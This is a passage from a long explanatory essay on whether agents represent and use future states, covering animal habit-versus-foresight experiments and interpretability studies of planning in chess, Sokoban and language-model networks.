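| Richens and colleagues | Yes, of the results of actions, if goals are deep enough | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cifuentes | Yes, also with random choices or hidden states | Not shown | Not shown |

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The information could in principle be spread over a table that lists a separate first move for every either-or goal.

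Such a table has much in common with a model. The 20-state test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For each one, the table would list the right first move for every value of *k*. A shorter version would record only the value at which the right move changes, which is practically a list of transition probabilities. The same is true of Controller C with a complete table of thresholds. Once a table covers enough goals, the most compact way to write it down may be as a world model.

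Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no physical agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent that did well at all of them would have to work out its answers from something much smaller. That would plausibly include a stored model, but this inference rests on the storage limits of brains and computers, and the theorems do not prove it. Even if the agent has a model, only its inner workings or a suitable experiment could show whether it uses the model.

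### The world as its own model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued, in Richens and colleagues' summary, that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action, without explicit representations. A robot that can look again before every move does not need to predict what it will see. Researchers in artificial life have since built many agents that seem to work this way, and Virgo and colleagues designed their theorem partly to account for them.

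The theorems do not contradict Brooks where the present scene shows what to do next. A thermostat, for example, can read the temperature whenever it needs to. But the robot in front of the button has to turn left or right before it has ever pressed the button, and it cannot tell how often the door will open by looking at it. If the robot is to make such choices well, its policy must already contain that information.

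It could get around this by experimenting first, as Ashby's homeostat did by trying one setting after another. Richens and colleagues point out that an animal may not get repeated attempts if failure can kill it. They conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They have proved this for the kinds of agent and environment they consider, if "model-free" means lacking this information. But engineers usually use the term for an agent built without a separate model, and the theorem is compatible with training such an agent, as long as the information ends up somewhere in its policy. Brooks may therefore be right that engineers need not build in a model, but wrong that a sufficiently versatile agent can do without the information a model contains.

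## How experiments separate foresight from habit in animals

A heater controller that forecasts and one with a long enough table of thresholds can behave identically, and the theorems about control do not distinguish between them. Psychologists have the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat may press because it expects food and wants it, which psychologists call goal-directed behavior, or because pressing has produced food before and the sight of the lever now triggers the movement, which they call habit. To find out which, researchers change the rat's situation, much as installing a new radiator reveals the difference between controller B and controller C.

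### Dickinson's two criteria

Most of these experiments follow Dickinson, who set two criteria for a goal-directed action. Okasha explains that the goal criterion requires the action to depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome. The instrumental criterion requires the action to depend on its causal link to the outcome. For example, the animal must be able to learn that food that used to follow one action now follows another. In effect, the criteria test for a desire and a belief, the two states that Woodfield thought a goal required.

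Simple machines can come close to meeting either criterion without forecasting anything. Controller A heats for longer when someone turns its dial from 20 to 22, so its behaviour depends on its current target. Ashby's homeostat found new settings when he reversed a connection, so its behaviour depended on the effects of its actions. Whether meeting the criteria shows that an animal has foresight therefore depends on the details of the tests.

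### Devaluing the food

The test of the goal criterion, outcome devaluation, has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats some pellets and then receives a drug that makes it ill, usually lithium chloride. After this has happened a few times, it refuses the pellets.
3. The rat returns to the lever. It can press as much as it likes, but no pellets arrive.

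The rat has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. If it now presses less, it must have combined two things it learned separately: that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad.

The experimenter withholds the food in the last stage because, if pellets still arrived, even a rat with no expectations could learn from each one that pressing is no longer rewarding. In the experiment reported in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press a different lever for each of two signals. Rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as other rats while no pellets came, but they pressed less when the researchers delivered pellets again.

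Any rat gradually stops pressing when no food comes, so a test without food needs a comparison group. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one food for pressing and another for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, and the others ill after eating the free food, so that each group developed an aversion to one food. In the test without food, the first group pressed less. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, since both groups had been ill after eating a familiar food. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

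Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training, in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*. Before the devaluation, some rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500. In the test, only the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less. The rats with 500 now disliked the food too, but they pressed as much as similar rats that still liked it. This result became the standard evidence that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

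Neither result fully separates foresight from habit. Dickinson noted in 1985 that even briefly trained rats kept up some pressing that the devaluation did not affect, so habit and expectation may both contribute to the same behaviour. A rat can also fail the test without acting from habit. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe rats that had learned to work for a sugar solution while hungry. Making them thirsty changed how much they worked for it only if they had already tried the solution and dry food while thirsty. The other rats apparently had not yet learned what the solution was worth to a thirsty animal.

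### Weakening the link between pressing and food

To test the instrumental criterion, researchers leave the food's value alone and make the action less necessary for getting it. Balleine explains that this procedure, contingency degradation, raises the probability of the food arriving without the action. The usual measure is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose that in each second a press brings a pellet with probability 0.05, and that no pellet comes without a press. ΔP, the difference between the probability of a pellet with a press and without one, is then 0.05. The experimenter then adds free pellets, with probability 0.05 in each second without a press. A press brings a pellet as often as before, but ΔP is zero because the rat would do equally well by sitting still. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that animals become less likely to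 perform an action when rewards come just as often without it. The rat would have no reason to slow down if each rewarded press simply strengthened a connection between the lever and the movement.

The experimenter can go further and make the action prevent the reward. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small lit area signalled food. It pecked at the light, although pecking had no effect on the food. The researchers then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. The pigeon kept pecking and no food came, so the light stopped signalling food and the pecking died out. Food then followed the light again, and the pecking resumed. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Heyes and Dickinson point out that the pecking returned because not pecking had brought food, which makes no sense if the pigeon was pecking to get food.

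Dickinson needed both criteria because an animal can approach something that signals food without any belief about what approaching will achieve, and this approach is often sensitive to the current value of the food. In an experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013), rats learned to turn away from a lever whose appearance signalled a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. When the researchers made the rats short of salt for the first time, the rats went up to the lever and nibbled it at once, before they had tasted the salt in that state. The rats responded to the change in value, but the salty water came whether or not they touched the lever.

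The contingency degradation and devaluation tests do not seem to measure a single ability. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) cite work in which damage to parts of the hippocampal system made rats insensitive to contingency degradation but not to devaluation.

### A cached value of 10

Reinforcement learning describes two kinds of learner that might explain the rat's behavior. A model-free learner stores a cached value for each action, which is an average of the rewards that action has brought. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how good each result is, and uses these to work out an action's value when it has to choose. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe how researchers came to identify habits with model-free learning and goal-directed choices with model-based learning.

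Suppose pressing a lever always produces a pellet worth 10, and the rat could groom itself instead, which is worth 1. After long training, a model-free rat has a cached value of 10 for pressing. A model-based rat gets the same figure by calculation:

value of pressing = P(pellet | press) × value of pellet = 1 × 10 = 10.

A model-based rat and a model-free rat both press a lever for food pellets. An experimenter then makes the pellets worthless to them while they are away from the lever. The model-based rat recalculates the value of pressing as 1 × 0 = 0 and grooms instead. The model-free rat still presses, because it has not pressed the lever since the pellets lost their value and so its cached value for pressing is still 10.

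The rat acting from habit stops only after enough disappointing presses. If each press moves the cached value a tenth of the way towards the value of what the rat received, now 0, the cached value goes from 10 to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29. It takes 22 presses to fall below the value of grooming. The two rats therefore differ most clearly at the start of the test, and Shea (2008) accordingly treats an immediate response to devaluation as the mark of the goal-directed system.

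A cached value is quick to use but slow to correct. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain can use either cached values or planning, and relies on whichever is less uncertain. With little experience, planning makes better use of the few facts available, but after hundreds of lever presses the cached value is reliable. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* emphasises time instead, because a habit gives an answer faster than planning does. To reproduce the effect that Adams found, it uses a simulated rat that has to press a lever and then visit the food tray for a reward of 1, which poisoning changes to −1. Both theories explain why an animal capable of foresight might stop using it.

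### Habits that fail to appear

The theories explain a result that is less dependable than textbooks suggest. A review, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, notes that in many experiments actions do not become habitual even after extensive training. Colwill and Rescorla found in the 1980s that rats that learned two actions for two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) tested whether having two foods was responsible. They gave all their rats extensive training and about the same amounts of both foods, but only the rats that had to choose between two actions to get them remained sensitive.

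Other experiments complicate the sequence from foresight to habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats pressed less for devalued food after 16 training sessions but not after two or eight, so they were insensitive to the food's value early in training. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that, after at least 100 sessions, rats that had just drunk alcohol still pressed less for it, though individual animals varied. The effect of brief training has been more consistent in other species. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), briefly trained mice pressed less after 45 minutes with the flavour of liquid food they had been working for than after the same time with a different flavour.

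Overtraining has mostly failed to produce habits in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days of training kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of training did not. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues described five failed attempts to induce habits in people. Two other teams also failed to reproduce the effect of extra training. They found that many people didn't adjust their pressing after either amount of training, and suggested that the task creates habits within a day.

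Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose a simpler explanation, which is that many of those people still wanted the snack. A person who is full may want to save it for later, or may press to avoid boredom. Their own experiment used money instead. After one or three days of training, 107 students learned that one of two rewards now meant a loss. Both groups pressed less for that reward, and extra training did not make them less sensitive to the change. Of the students with three days of training, 77% fell into the group that adjusted most, compared with 56% of those with one day. The students who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued reward as more pleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. This is a serious problem for the older results, because a person who presses for something they still want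 is acting toward a goal rather than out of habit.

Molinero and colleagues instead used contingency degradation, which makes a reward depend less on the action. In the first of three experiments, 50 students spent three days responding to shapes on a screen for coins. One shape appeared in 24 two-minute training blocks and another in only six. During training, responding within a given second brought coins with probability 0.6, and waiting never did. In the test, responding still paid with probability 0.6 but waiting paid with probability 0.9, so the difference between the two (ΔP) went from 0.6 to −0.3. The students' response rate fell from 0.90 to 0.38 per second for the heavily trained shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. None of the three experiments showed that overtraining made people keep responding when waiting paid better.

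The students' flexibility is not clear evidence of planning, because a model-free learner can also learn that waiting gives better results. If it moves its cached value for waiting 30% of the way towards each new result, on average it will value waiting above responding after four seconds of waiting. Unlike a devaluation test run without food, this test lets the learner experience the new results while it chooses.

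People may still form habits that they can override when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe people who made their old, practised responses when they had to respond very quickly, but responded correctly when they had longer to prepare. But the evidence depends on the method. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared devaluation with a task in which people had to learn new responses to familiar signals, and the two methods gave different results. With only two possible responses, the researchers could not easily tell a slip into habit from a random error.

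### The two-step task

Devaluation usually gives one main comparison per animal, after long training. *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task designed to detect planning from one choice to the next. A person first chooses between two symbols. One leads to one screen (call it blue) 70% of the time and to another (call it green) 30% of the time, and the other symbol does the reverse. On each screen the person chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

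The informative trials are those in which something unlikely happens. Suppose a person chooses the left symbol, which usually leads to blue, but gets the green screen and wins. A model-free learner raises its cached value for the left symbol and is more likely to choose it again. A planner concludes that green is good. If it now values green at 0.6 and blue at 0.4, then

left = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

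right = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54,

so it switches to the right symbol, which it did not choose when it won.

Daw and colleagues found signs of both model-free learning and planning. People were more likely to repeat a choice after winning, as a model-free learner would be, but this tendency depended on whether they had reached the screen that choice usually led to, as a planner's would. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (2014) reports the same combination in 17 people. People from that group also chose a symbol less often after the experimenters devalued the reward paired with it.

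Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that behaviour in tasks of this kind can look like planning when it isn't. After enough practice, an animal could learn to recognise whether blue or green is currently the better screen, and have a cached value for each symbol in each of those situations. It would then switch to the right symbol after winning on green, without predicting where the symbol leads. This is a particular concern in animal experiments, because animals need a lot of training to do the task at all.

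In *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare argued that the task can also make planners look partly habitual. When they gave people fuller instructions, people behaved almost entirely like planners. They also showed by simulation that a pure planner who misunderstands the task can produce the usual mix of planning and habit, and many people do misunderstand it. The mixed pattern is therefore weak evidence for two systems, although the people in this experiment do seem to have used some model of how the symbols led to the screens.

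### Stored predictions of future states

A learner can also do part of the planning in advance. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how often the learner can expect to visit each later state from its present one, and gives less weight to visits further in the future:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ].

Here *s* is the present state and *s′* a possible later one. The term 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the learner is in *s′* after *t* steps and 0 otherwise, the sum runs over *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The learner stores the reward *R* in each state separately and multiplies the two to get the value of its present state:

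V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), added up over all *s′*.

For example, suppose room 1 leads to room 3 and then room 5, which has a reward of 10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then room 6, which has a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, room 5 is two steps from room 1, so M(1, 5) = 0.9² = 0.81. Room 1 is then worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and room 2 is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

An experimenter now either swaps the rewards in rooms 5 and 6 or switches the routes so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The learner discovers the change by starting in rooms 3 and 4, and never goes back to rooms 1 and 2. Either change makes room 2 the better place to start.

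| Learner | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the rewards swap | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the routes cross |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 8.1 and 0.81 (wrong) | 8.1 and 0.81 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 0.81 and 8.1 (right) | 8.1 and 0.81 (wrong) |
| Step-by-step planner | 0.81 and 8.1 (right) | 0.81 and 8.1 (right) |

The successor representation handles the new rewards because only the reward values in its sum have to change. It fails with the new routes because its stored prediction for room 1 still leads to room 5. An agent using it would have to start from room 1 again, or somehow rehearse the journey, to correct that prediction.

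Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran this comparison with people in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*. Participants learned two sequences of states, relearned only the later parts with either the rewards or the routes changed, and then indicated which starting state they preferred. Their preferences shifted more when the rewards changed than when the routes changed, as one would expect if they relied partly on stored predictions. But many people adjusted somewhat to the new routes, so the successor representation cannot be the whole explanation either.

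In the devaluation test, a rat with a successor representation would stop pressing for a devalued pellet at once, just as a planner would, because it stores a prediction that pressing leads to the pellet. It would not need to imagine the press and its result at the moment of choice. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a rat has information about the outcome, but not that it plans. To show planning, an experimenter would also have to change the route to the outcome, for example by moving the wall between an animal and its food.

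### Spiders, jays and ravens

Outside the laboratory, the same behaviour can often be read as either foresight or habit. For example, Okasha attributed the *Portia* spider's detours to a simple rule about horizontal lines. He took this account from Louise Barrett, who argued in 2011 that simple mechanisms can produce complex behaviour by exploiting regularities in an animal's surroundings.

Later experiments make it hard to believe that the spider only follows such a rule. In *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) tested 15 species of *Portia* and related spiders. Each spider started on top of a tower, where it could see two boxes, one with prey in it and one without. Water surrounded the tower's platform, and the only dry way to each box was along a roundabout walkway. Once the spider climbed down, it could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes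 had to pass the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species took the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

The spider chose a walkway when the prey was out of sight, so a rule that uses only what is in view cannot explain its choice. It must have kept some information from the tower. But it may have followed a rule about lines while scanning, fixed on the walkway where the scan ended and remembered to go there. In that case, it would have stored a direction without comparing where the two routes lead. The evidence now seems to favour some foresight, contrary to Barrett's account, though how much is still unclear.

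Western scrub jays hide food and dig it up later. *Interacting Cache Memories* (Clayton, Yu and Dickinson, 2003) reports an experiment with them that resembles a devaluation test. The jays had learned to dig for hidden crickets after one day, when the crickets were still fresh, but not after four days, when they had rotted. While some crickets were still hidden, the researchers gave the jays new information about how fast crickets rot, and the jays reversed their preferences when they searched. They had not dug up any crickets in between, so a cached value for digging at those places could not have produced the change.

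The evidence that jays plan is more open to dispute. Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-Jays*, gave jays breakfast in one room on some mornings and nothing in another room on others. When the birds unexpectedly got nuts to hide one evening, they hid most of them in the room with no breakfast. They may have expected to be hungry there, or the room may have reminded them of hunger and so triggered the hiding. In a second experiment, the birds got a different breakfast in each room, so they never went hungry, and they tended to hide each food in the room that usually lacked it. This result counts against the hunger explanation, though a bird with an inherited tendency to spread each food around might do the same.

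Jays also protect their stores from thieves. Okasha reports that Clayton, Emery and Dickinson use beliefs and desires to explain why the birds delay hiding food while other birds watch and choose places that are out of view. Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012) used a simulation to show that a simpler explanation was possible. Their simulated jay had no idea what other birds knew, but it moved its food to new hiding places because stress made it hide more. Thom and Clayton (2013) then tested this explanation in real jays and found that stress did not account for their behaviour.

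Ravens and apes have passed tests in which they choose a tool or token now and use or exchange it for a better reward later. *What can associative learning do for planning?* examines these results with simulated animals that learn only by association. The ravens had earned many rewards with the tool and the token before the test, so the objects had acquired a high value. The simulated ravens almost never took a small immediate reward instead of the token, even though they made no predictions about the future. A cached value for the object is therefore enough to produce what looks like patience for the sake of a future reward.

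### Is the causal criterion too strict?

None of the spiders had to learn which of its actions caused what, so a psychologist applying Dickinson's instrumental criterion would have no grounds for calling their detours goal-directed. Okasha agrees with Carruthers and with Allen and Bekoff that this criterion is too demanding. An animal needs such causal learning to reason that if it did one thing, it would get another, but it may be able to act on something like a belief and a desire without reasoning that way. Okasha suggests a vaguer standard, which requires behaviour so flexible and complex that no explanation without beliefs and desires is feasible.

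Allen and Bekoff had also argued that the laboratory tests take too little account of an animal's evolution and natural surroundings, and that no single experiment can settle what an animal believes. In one experiment they discussed, a food bowl moved away when chicks walked towards it, and the chicks kept walking towards it even though they could reach it only by walking away. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still reasonably believe that approaching food works, if it had brought them food even 30% of the time.

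Heyes and Dickinson reply that such a belief would not explain the pigeon, which started pecking again after a run of trials in which *not* pecking brought food. They accept that no single test is decisive, but they want some result that would count against crediting an animal with beliefs. Otherwise, people will also use beliefs to explain why a sunflower turns towards the sun. They add that evolution makes even mindless behaviour look sensible in natural conditions, so researchers have to test animals in conditions that their ancestors did not meet.

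This last argument is convincing, and Okasha also thinks experiments are generally necessary. But unnatural conditions do not have to involve a new link between an action and a reward. Cross and Jackson's towers and water were also unnatural, and they revealed something about what the spiders had stored. The instrumental criterion seems best suited to showing that an animal knows what its own actions cause. It is less suitable as a minimum requirement for having a goal, because an animal that fails it may still represent what it is seeking.

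### What a habit favours

An overtrained rat still has a built-in preference in the broad sense, since past learning has given it a standing tendency to press a lever that normally brings it food. It may also show persistence and plasticity by walking round an obstacle to get back to the lever. Nagel could have called its pressing goal-directed, as he did the regulation of water in human blood. Dickinson would not, partly because he defines the term differently.

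The devaluation test also provides evidence about *which* outcome the behaviour favours, which is hard to tell from watching undisturbed behaviour. While the rat likes pellets, we would expect it to press the lever whether it is trying to get pellets or just tends to press levers. After the pellets are devalued, we would expect it to stop if it was trying to get them. In some experiments, animals have kept performing the first action in a sequence but left out the final one that would have brought them the unwanted reward. If a rat presses the lever but doesn't collect the pellet, it is hard to argue that getting the pellet is its goal.

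The computational account leads to the same conclusion, because the cached value of 10 attached to pressing contains no reference to a pellet. That value comes from the rat's past rather than from anything the rat now represents. *Habits Without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) goes further, suggesting that a habit may consist only of repeating what one has often done in the same situation. In that case, reward matters only because it made the rat press often, and the habit itself contains no preference.

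Experiments on habits do not show that every goal requires a forecast. Controller A predicts nothing, but its preference is for a state of the room, whereas the overtrained rat's is for a movement. The experiments therefore give a good reason to distinguish favouring an outcome from favouring an action, but they have mostly used animals that must learn what a lever does before they can want to press it. Wanting the food does not help such an animal choose the lever unless it also has some information about what pressing the lever produces.

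## Whether trained networks represent future states

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network while it acts, change some of them and watch what it does next. This lets them investigate whether a network trained only by practice, with no built-in model of its surroundings, has learned to predict future states, and whether it uses those predictions. A psychologist, by contrast, has to infer from a rat's lever presses whether it expects food.

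Researchers usually look for representations of future states with a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. If a probe can predict the network's next five moves, the activity contains information about them, but the network may not be using that information. Suppose controller A also records how fast the room is warming, on a memory chip connected to nothing else. An engineer could use the chip to predict the overshoot, but wiping it would not change when the heater switches off. Some outputs are also predictable without any planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

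To find out whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the part of the network's activity that carries it and see whether the behaviour changes to match. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such interventions as the way to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store information about them.

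### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess programs usually search through many possible continuations, but the policy network of Leela Chess Zero can propose a move without this search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, tested the network on puzzles that are hard to judge without considering later moves. Jenner's team replaced parts of the network's activity and measured the effect on its choice of move. Changes at the squares where later moves in the best sequence would land had unusually large effects, so the network was using information about those moves.

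Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and some evidence that the network considers more than one sequence. Both findings depended heavily on the board position.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

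In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and reward. Its designers gave it no separate model of the game, but networks of this kind solve more puzzles when they are made to stand still for a few steps before moving, which may mean they use the extra steps to plan.

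Bush and colleagues require a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They first trained probes to predict whether, and in which direction, the network would later push a box off each square. Other probes predicted how the player would enter each square. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for that square, yet it was far more accurate than a similar probe given the board itself, so most of the computation behind the predictions had happened in the network rather than in the probe.

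The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles the network began with a blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one, and the researchers took this as a sign that it was evaluating routes. The evidence for evaluation comes from selected examples, but the predictions also became more accurate on average when the network had to wait.

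The test of the third condition used levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Layer changed | Player goes the long way | Same, with random patterns | Box goes the long way | Same, with random patterns |
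|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely, but the probes' patterns were much more reliable. This is good evidence that the decoded routes guide the network's behaviour.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of the same design and found that it stores its routes in parts of its memory they call path channels. Each path channel stands for a direction, and high activity at a square means a box there will move that way. When they wiped what the 59 path channels carried over from one step to the next, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. The drop was only 10.5% when they wiped the 37 other channels, but 41.3% when they wiped a random 37 of the path channels.

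The connections between these channels shift activity one square in the direction of the move, so they encode where a push will leave the box. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a route and erases it, so another route can replace it. The network has learned part of a world model that nobody built in, which fits Richens and colleagues' theorem about general agents.

The same study shows that a probe can mislead even when the network does have a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the network's action by changing its plan for the player's movements. Changing the path channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the patterns from earlier probes. Those probes had partly relied on channels that vary with the plan but have no causal effect.

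The network also has a preference that it does not seem to represent. It lost 0.1 points for each step in training, so it learned to favour short routes, but the activity along a route is no weaker when the route is long. The network usually chooses the short route because the two ends of that plan grow and meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. So the network represents where the boxes will go, but its preference for short routes is built into the way plans grow, much as 20 degrees is built into controller C.

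### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To complete a rhyming couplet, it could write the line without planning a rhyme and look for one when it reaches the last word, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "a starving rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted activity for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in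 only about half the poems they examined.

Hanna and Ameisen based a definition of planning on this kind of evidence. An internal state counts as a plan for a word if it causes the model to write that word later and also to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", but it would write "is" anyway, so the second condition fails.

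The simplest test used the sentence opening "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to produce "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably produced "an" where it was needed. Removing the activity for "accountant" and similar words made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying that activity by five often helped, even in some of the smaller models.

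The couplets gave weaker results. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and the researchers could often steer it to a new rhyme. But the words the steered model wrote before the rhyme made the new rhyme no easier to reach than its original words did. The model seems to have represented the sound it needed without choosing earlier words to lead to it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a sharper difference between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Replacing that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme changed Gemma-3-27B's rhyme up to 63% of the time. That figure is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, with results ranging from 40% to 90%. The same replacement had almost no effect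 in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models rely instead on the activity at the last word of the first line, and changing that activity did change the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) used a different intervention and, as Ma and Rui report, also found that most open models up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word.

Even in Gemma, the replacement shows only that the model carries information about a required sound across the line break, and it may not yet have chosen a word. A required sound is more like the setting on controller A's dial than controller B's forecast. The Claude result is stronger evidence that a model represents a future state, because a particular word shaped the line that led to it.

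### What a language model represents in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for representations of a map and a sequence of moves in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The model received a text picture of a grid with walls and a goal, and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as "go right".

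Probes were trained to identify what was in each square from the model's activity just before it started reasoning. The better probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, where a simpler, linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time. The decoded maps usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but showed the walls poorly.

Such a map could help explain the agent's mistakes. If the map places the goal one square too far left, the agent may make a move that is sensible on the map but wrong on the real grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of this would happen by chance, since on an open grid two of the four moves often lead towards the goal. Overall, the real grid predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. Averaged over grid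 sizes, 86.9% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent represents position only approximately, and that reducing it to a single square loses information.

A decoder trained to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once could not guess later moves from its own earlier guesses. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from the model's activity before reasoning, and 66.5% from the activity afterwards. For longer sequences, accuracy fell after reasoning. The decoder got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time before reasoning and less often afterwards. Map accuracy also fell, from 75% to 60%. Reasoning seems to shift what the model represents from the broad layout of the grid towards its next action.

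The figure of 7.3% is far above random guessing, which would succeed about once in a thousand tries (0.25⁵). But routes often run straight. If the agent repeats its previous move 60% of the time, a decoder that knows only the first move, and repeats it, would get all five right with probability

0.415 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 5.4%.

The 60% figure is invented, but it illustrates how knowing one move could account for much of the apparent five-move plan. The evidence for a long plan is therefore weaker here than in Sokoban.

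The interventions were also less successful. The researchers copied activity between runs on pairs of grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did, but the main text reports this only for the grid symbols themselves and for the point just before the answer. Copying all layers at the grid symbols is much like showing the model a different grid, and by the time the model answers, its written reasoning has usually determined the move. So the model clearly uses the grid, but there is no evidence yet that it uses the map or the plan that the probes found.

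### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues also put keys in some of the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial. It could evidently put off heading to the goal until it had made the goal reachable.

When the door was removed but the key was left in place, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of trials. It picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Non-optimal moves made up under 3% of the total, and about half of all moves in an open grid would bring the agent closer to any given square, but 75% still suggests that the agent was drawn to the key. In another layout, with two equally short routes, the agent picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of trials.

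The researchers conjecture that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task does not always suppress this association. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained in detail how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. An agent that processed them only superficially might fetch the key just in case. Repeating the trials without that passage, or with a meaningless symbol in place of the key, would help distinguish the two explanations.

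One system can both plan and be drawn to something for no good reason, and the chess network is another example. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in puzzles the network "forgets", tendencies learned in training override its look-ahead. So even if the network plans in one position, planning may not decide its move in the next.

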